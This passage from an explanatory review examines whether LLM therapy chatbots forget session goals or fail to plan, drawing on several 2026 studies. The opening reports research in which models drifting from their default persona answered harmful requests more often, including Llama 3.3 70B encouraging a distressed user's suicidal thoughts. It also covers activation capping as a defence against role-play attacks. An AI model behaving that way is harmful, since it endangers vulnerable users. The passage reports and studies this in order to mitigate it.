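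The further a model drifted from its default character, the more often it answered harmful requests (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one staged conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues reduced this risk with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the network's internal state at one layer, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

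h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. Suppose v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3. The formula then adds 2 along the axis and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on tests of ability.

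It probably wouldn't have helped Lena, because a model can remain a perfectly ordinary assistant for ten replies and never set a practice task.

### What models rarely start

If models lack a plan, they should have the most trouble with steps that somebody has to initiate. Baldo and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared models with human clinicians. They worked with psychologists to define ten kinds of therapist message, which they call moves. A model then labelled messages from human sessions and from three models. Its labels agreed with those of five other psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with each other.

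The table gives the share of messages that contained each move.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting or validating | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Explaining how a problem works | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Planning a concrete step | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
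| Setting or choosing goals | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Forgetting can't easily explain why the models almost never taught a skill when they led the session, because they had no earlier exercise to forget.

In one transcript, a client says their marriage has ended and they feel very low and anxious. The human therapist suggests starting with the depression. Of 16 replies sampled from the models, 14 only asked a question, such as how long ago the divorce happened.

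The models set goals and planned steps about as often as the therapists, so they weren't simply aimless. Timing may be part of the difference. In the examples Baldo and colleagues print, a human therapist planned a step, explored for more than 50 turns, and returned to planning near the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 proposed one small action after another from about the middle of the session. A model following that pattern could give Lena five small tasks and never check whether any of them prepared her for the presentation.

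The models' instructions probably influenced these results. The developers limited each message to two sentences and told the models to do one thing at a time: ask a question, reflect, or propose a focus. Teaching a skill wasn't on that list. The developers also told the models to explore each subject in depth and not to rush to wrap up. The human therapists had no such limits, so some of the extra questions and the lack of skill teaching may reflect these instructions.

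Baldo and colleagues also gave the models the list of moves in two ways. One version put the full list in the system prompt. The other turned each move into a tool, a function the model can call, and required at least one call before every reply. They measured how far each model's mix of moves was from the therapists', averaged over all moves.

| Model | No list | List in the prompt | Moves as tools |
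|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5 points | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.3 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

The same information helped much more when the models had to make a choice before each reply, which suggests they weren't making one on their own. But calling a tool also reminds the models of the list each time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of being reminded.

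The tools also didn't give the models a plan for the session. When the models led, the share of messages that taught or practised a skill rose only from 0.3% to 1.9%. Teaching a skill takes several messages, and a model that picks one move at a time still has to choose to start teaching and then to continue.

### Adding a memory

If forgetting were the main problem, giving a model better access to the earlier conversation should solve most of it. Hierarchical Therapy Memory, from *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?*, is a fairly direct attempt to provide that access. It organises the conversation into an overall state and summaries of individual episodes, and needs no extra training. It consistently made sessions more coherent and replies faster.

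The improvement shows that models can make better use of a conversation when someone organises it for them. But a model can be coherent without keeping to the session's goal. A summary could record every detail of Lena's sleep and her boss's emails, and help the model discuss them more consistently, without bringing the model back to presentations. And if the overall state records what the session has achieved so far, it partly serves as a plan.

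*TheraMind* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines memory with planning. For each client message, the system estimates the client's emotion, its strength, and whether the client is cooperating or resisting. It uses these estimates to pick a strategy, such as supporting or challenging the client. It also identifies which phase of therapy the session has reached and looks up anything relevant from previous sessions. After each session, it scores how well the therapy worked and decides whether to keep the same method or switch, for example from CBT to a more client-centred approach.

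Hu and colleagues tested TheraMind in six sessions with each of 100 simulated clients based on real Chinese case reports. They compared it with 11 other systems, including DeepSeek-V3, counselling models and another counselling agent. TheraMind did best overall, especially on coherence, flexibility and attunement to the client over several sessions.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from memory. The retrieval component searches only previous sessions, so it can't stop a model from losing a goal set earlier in the current one. Within a session, the system relies on tracking the phase and choosing a strategy, and it has the full text of the current conversation. The system's advantage over several sessions could come from remembering the client, changing the treatment, or both.

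### Adding a plan

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the plan outside the language model. It divides a first CBT session into 11 stages, from the greeting and agenda to homework and feedback, each with a written goal. After every client message, a separate program scores how well the message meets the current goal, based on how similar the two are in meaning and whether the message implies that the goal has been met. The second check matters because "I don't know how I feel" resembles an answer to a question about mood without providing one.

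The session moves on if the score is high enough or the stage has used its allotted two to ten turns. Otherwise, a small trained network chooses one of seven intentions, such as clarifying, focusing or identifying feelings, and the language model writes a reply that carries it out.

The study compared DeepSAGE with six other systems in 100 simulated sessions each, all using GPT-4o-mini. Three of these comparisons bear on whether models forget or fail to plan:

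- One model had the whole protocol in its prompt and had to work out for itself which stage it was in.
- Another received the current stage and its goal from the outside program.
- A third version also received an intention, but a random one.

If the second model did better than the first, that would show that the difficulty was keeping track of the session, since both had a plan. Among the systems with outside stage control, DeepSAGE best balanced meeting the stages' goals with doing so efficiently. Its simulated clients also talked and disclosed more. This suggests that choosing the next step well adds something beyond knowing the stage.

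The measures favour DeepSAGE somewhat. The score for completing stages is the same one the outside program uses to decide when to move on. The disclosure score depends partly on how often the client uses words like "I" and "my", so it can rise as much when Lena talks about her boss as when she talks about presentations. The relief score compares the client's distress at the start with its lowest point in the session, so it doesn't count distress that returns before the end. The seven intentions also don't include teaching or practising a skill, although some of the stages call for explanations.

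A plan is also easier to follow when the client cooperates, as simulated clients usually do. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CARS, a client simulator in which resistance depends on the client's beliefs. The client becomes defensive if the counsellor's reply confirms a negative expectation, such as "people always tell me what to do", and cooperates if the reply eases that belief.

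Their counselling system, STREAMS, splits the work between two models. The Thinker reads the conversation and the client's emotion and picks one of 15 strategies, such as setting an agenda, reviewing homework, redirecting or confronting. The Presenter writes a reply that follows the strategy. Training rewards the Thinker when the client's emotion improves and when the session moves through its stages, and penalises steps that leave the current stage.

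Qin and colleagues compared 19 counsellor models, four of them versions of STREAMS, with cooperative clients and 30 resistant ones. A model judge scored general models such as GPT-5.4 highest even when clients resisted, but these models mostly explained things and asked for information, and avoided dealing with the resistance. More than 70% of the messages from these models' clients stayed cooperative. Other counselling models generally lost more points than STREAMS when clients resisted, while STREAMS used a wider mix of strategies.

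The higher scores for general models weaken the case for STREAMS, though Qin and colleagues may be right that the judge rewarded avoidance. The results also don't show that separating strategy from wording caused STREAMS's greater robustness, because STREAMS was also trained on 2,000 dialogues written by GPT-5.4, including resistant cases. Testing the effect of the separation would require training a single model to do both jobs with the same dialogues and rewards.

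### What would tell the two apart?

If models forget the goal as a session goes on, their responses should get worse only in the later parts, and a simple reminder should fix them. Problems should appear even in short sessions if models never plan for the goal, and repeating it should help much less.

| Test | If the goal fades | If there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the session from 20 replies to five | Most of the missing parts return | The parts are still missing |
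| Repeat the agreed goal before each reply | The session reaches the practice task | The session stays on presentations but may never reach the task |
| Ask a separate copy of the model what should happen next | It names a suitable step | It knows the goal but not the next step |

There is some evidence for both explanations. Models follow simple rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer, but improve when the rule was stated recently, which is consistent with forgetting. In therapy, the evidence for poor planning is stronger. ARC left out required techniques in sessions of about six minutes, and the models in Baldo and colleagues' study hardly ever began teaching a skill. But ARC had a lot to cover in that time, and the other models' instructions didn't encourage teaching, so neither result clearly shows poor planning.

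Even when a model has a written plan, it can be unclear why it strays from the goal of a session. The behavioural activation chatbot described earlier had a seven-phase plan, but it failed to return to it when a user kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The plan could have lost influence over the model's replies as the conversation went on, or the model may have been unable to get from that question back to the next step.

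No therapy study appears to have separated forgetting the goal from failing to plan for it. Most remedies address both at once, because telling a model which stage comes next also reminds it of the goal. A fair test would give two copies of the same model messages of equal length, at the same point before each reply, in both short and long sessions with the same clients. Before the sixth reply to Lena, one copy would be told that she wants to work on presentations and leave with a practice task. The other would also be told that the homework review is done, that five replies remain, and that it should now finish examining her fear of looking clueless. Neutral filler would bring the first message to the same length. If the plain reminder worked equally well, forgetting would be the better explanation. If only the second copy got Lena to her practice task, even in short sessions, the model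 had needed a plan.
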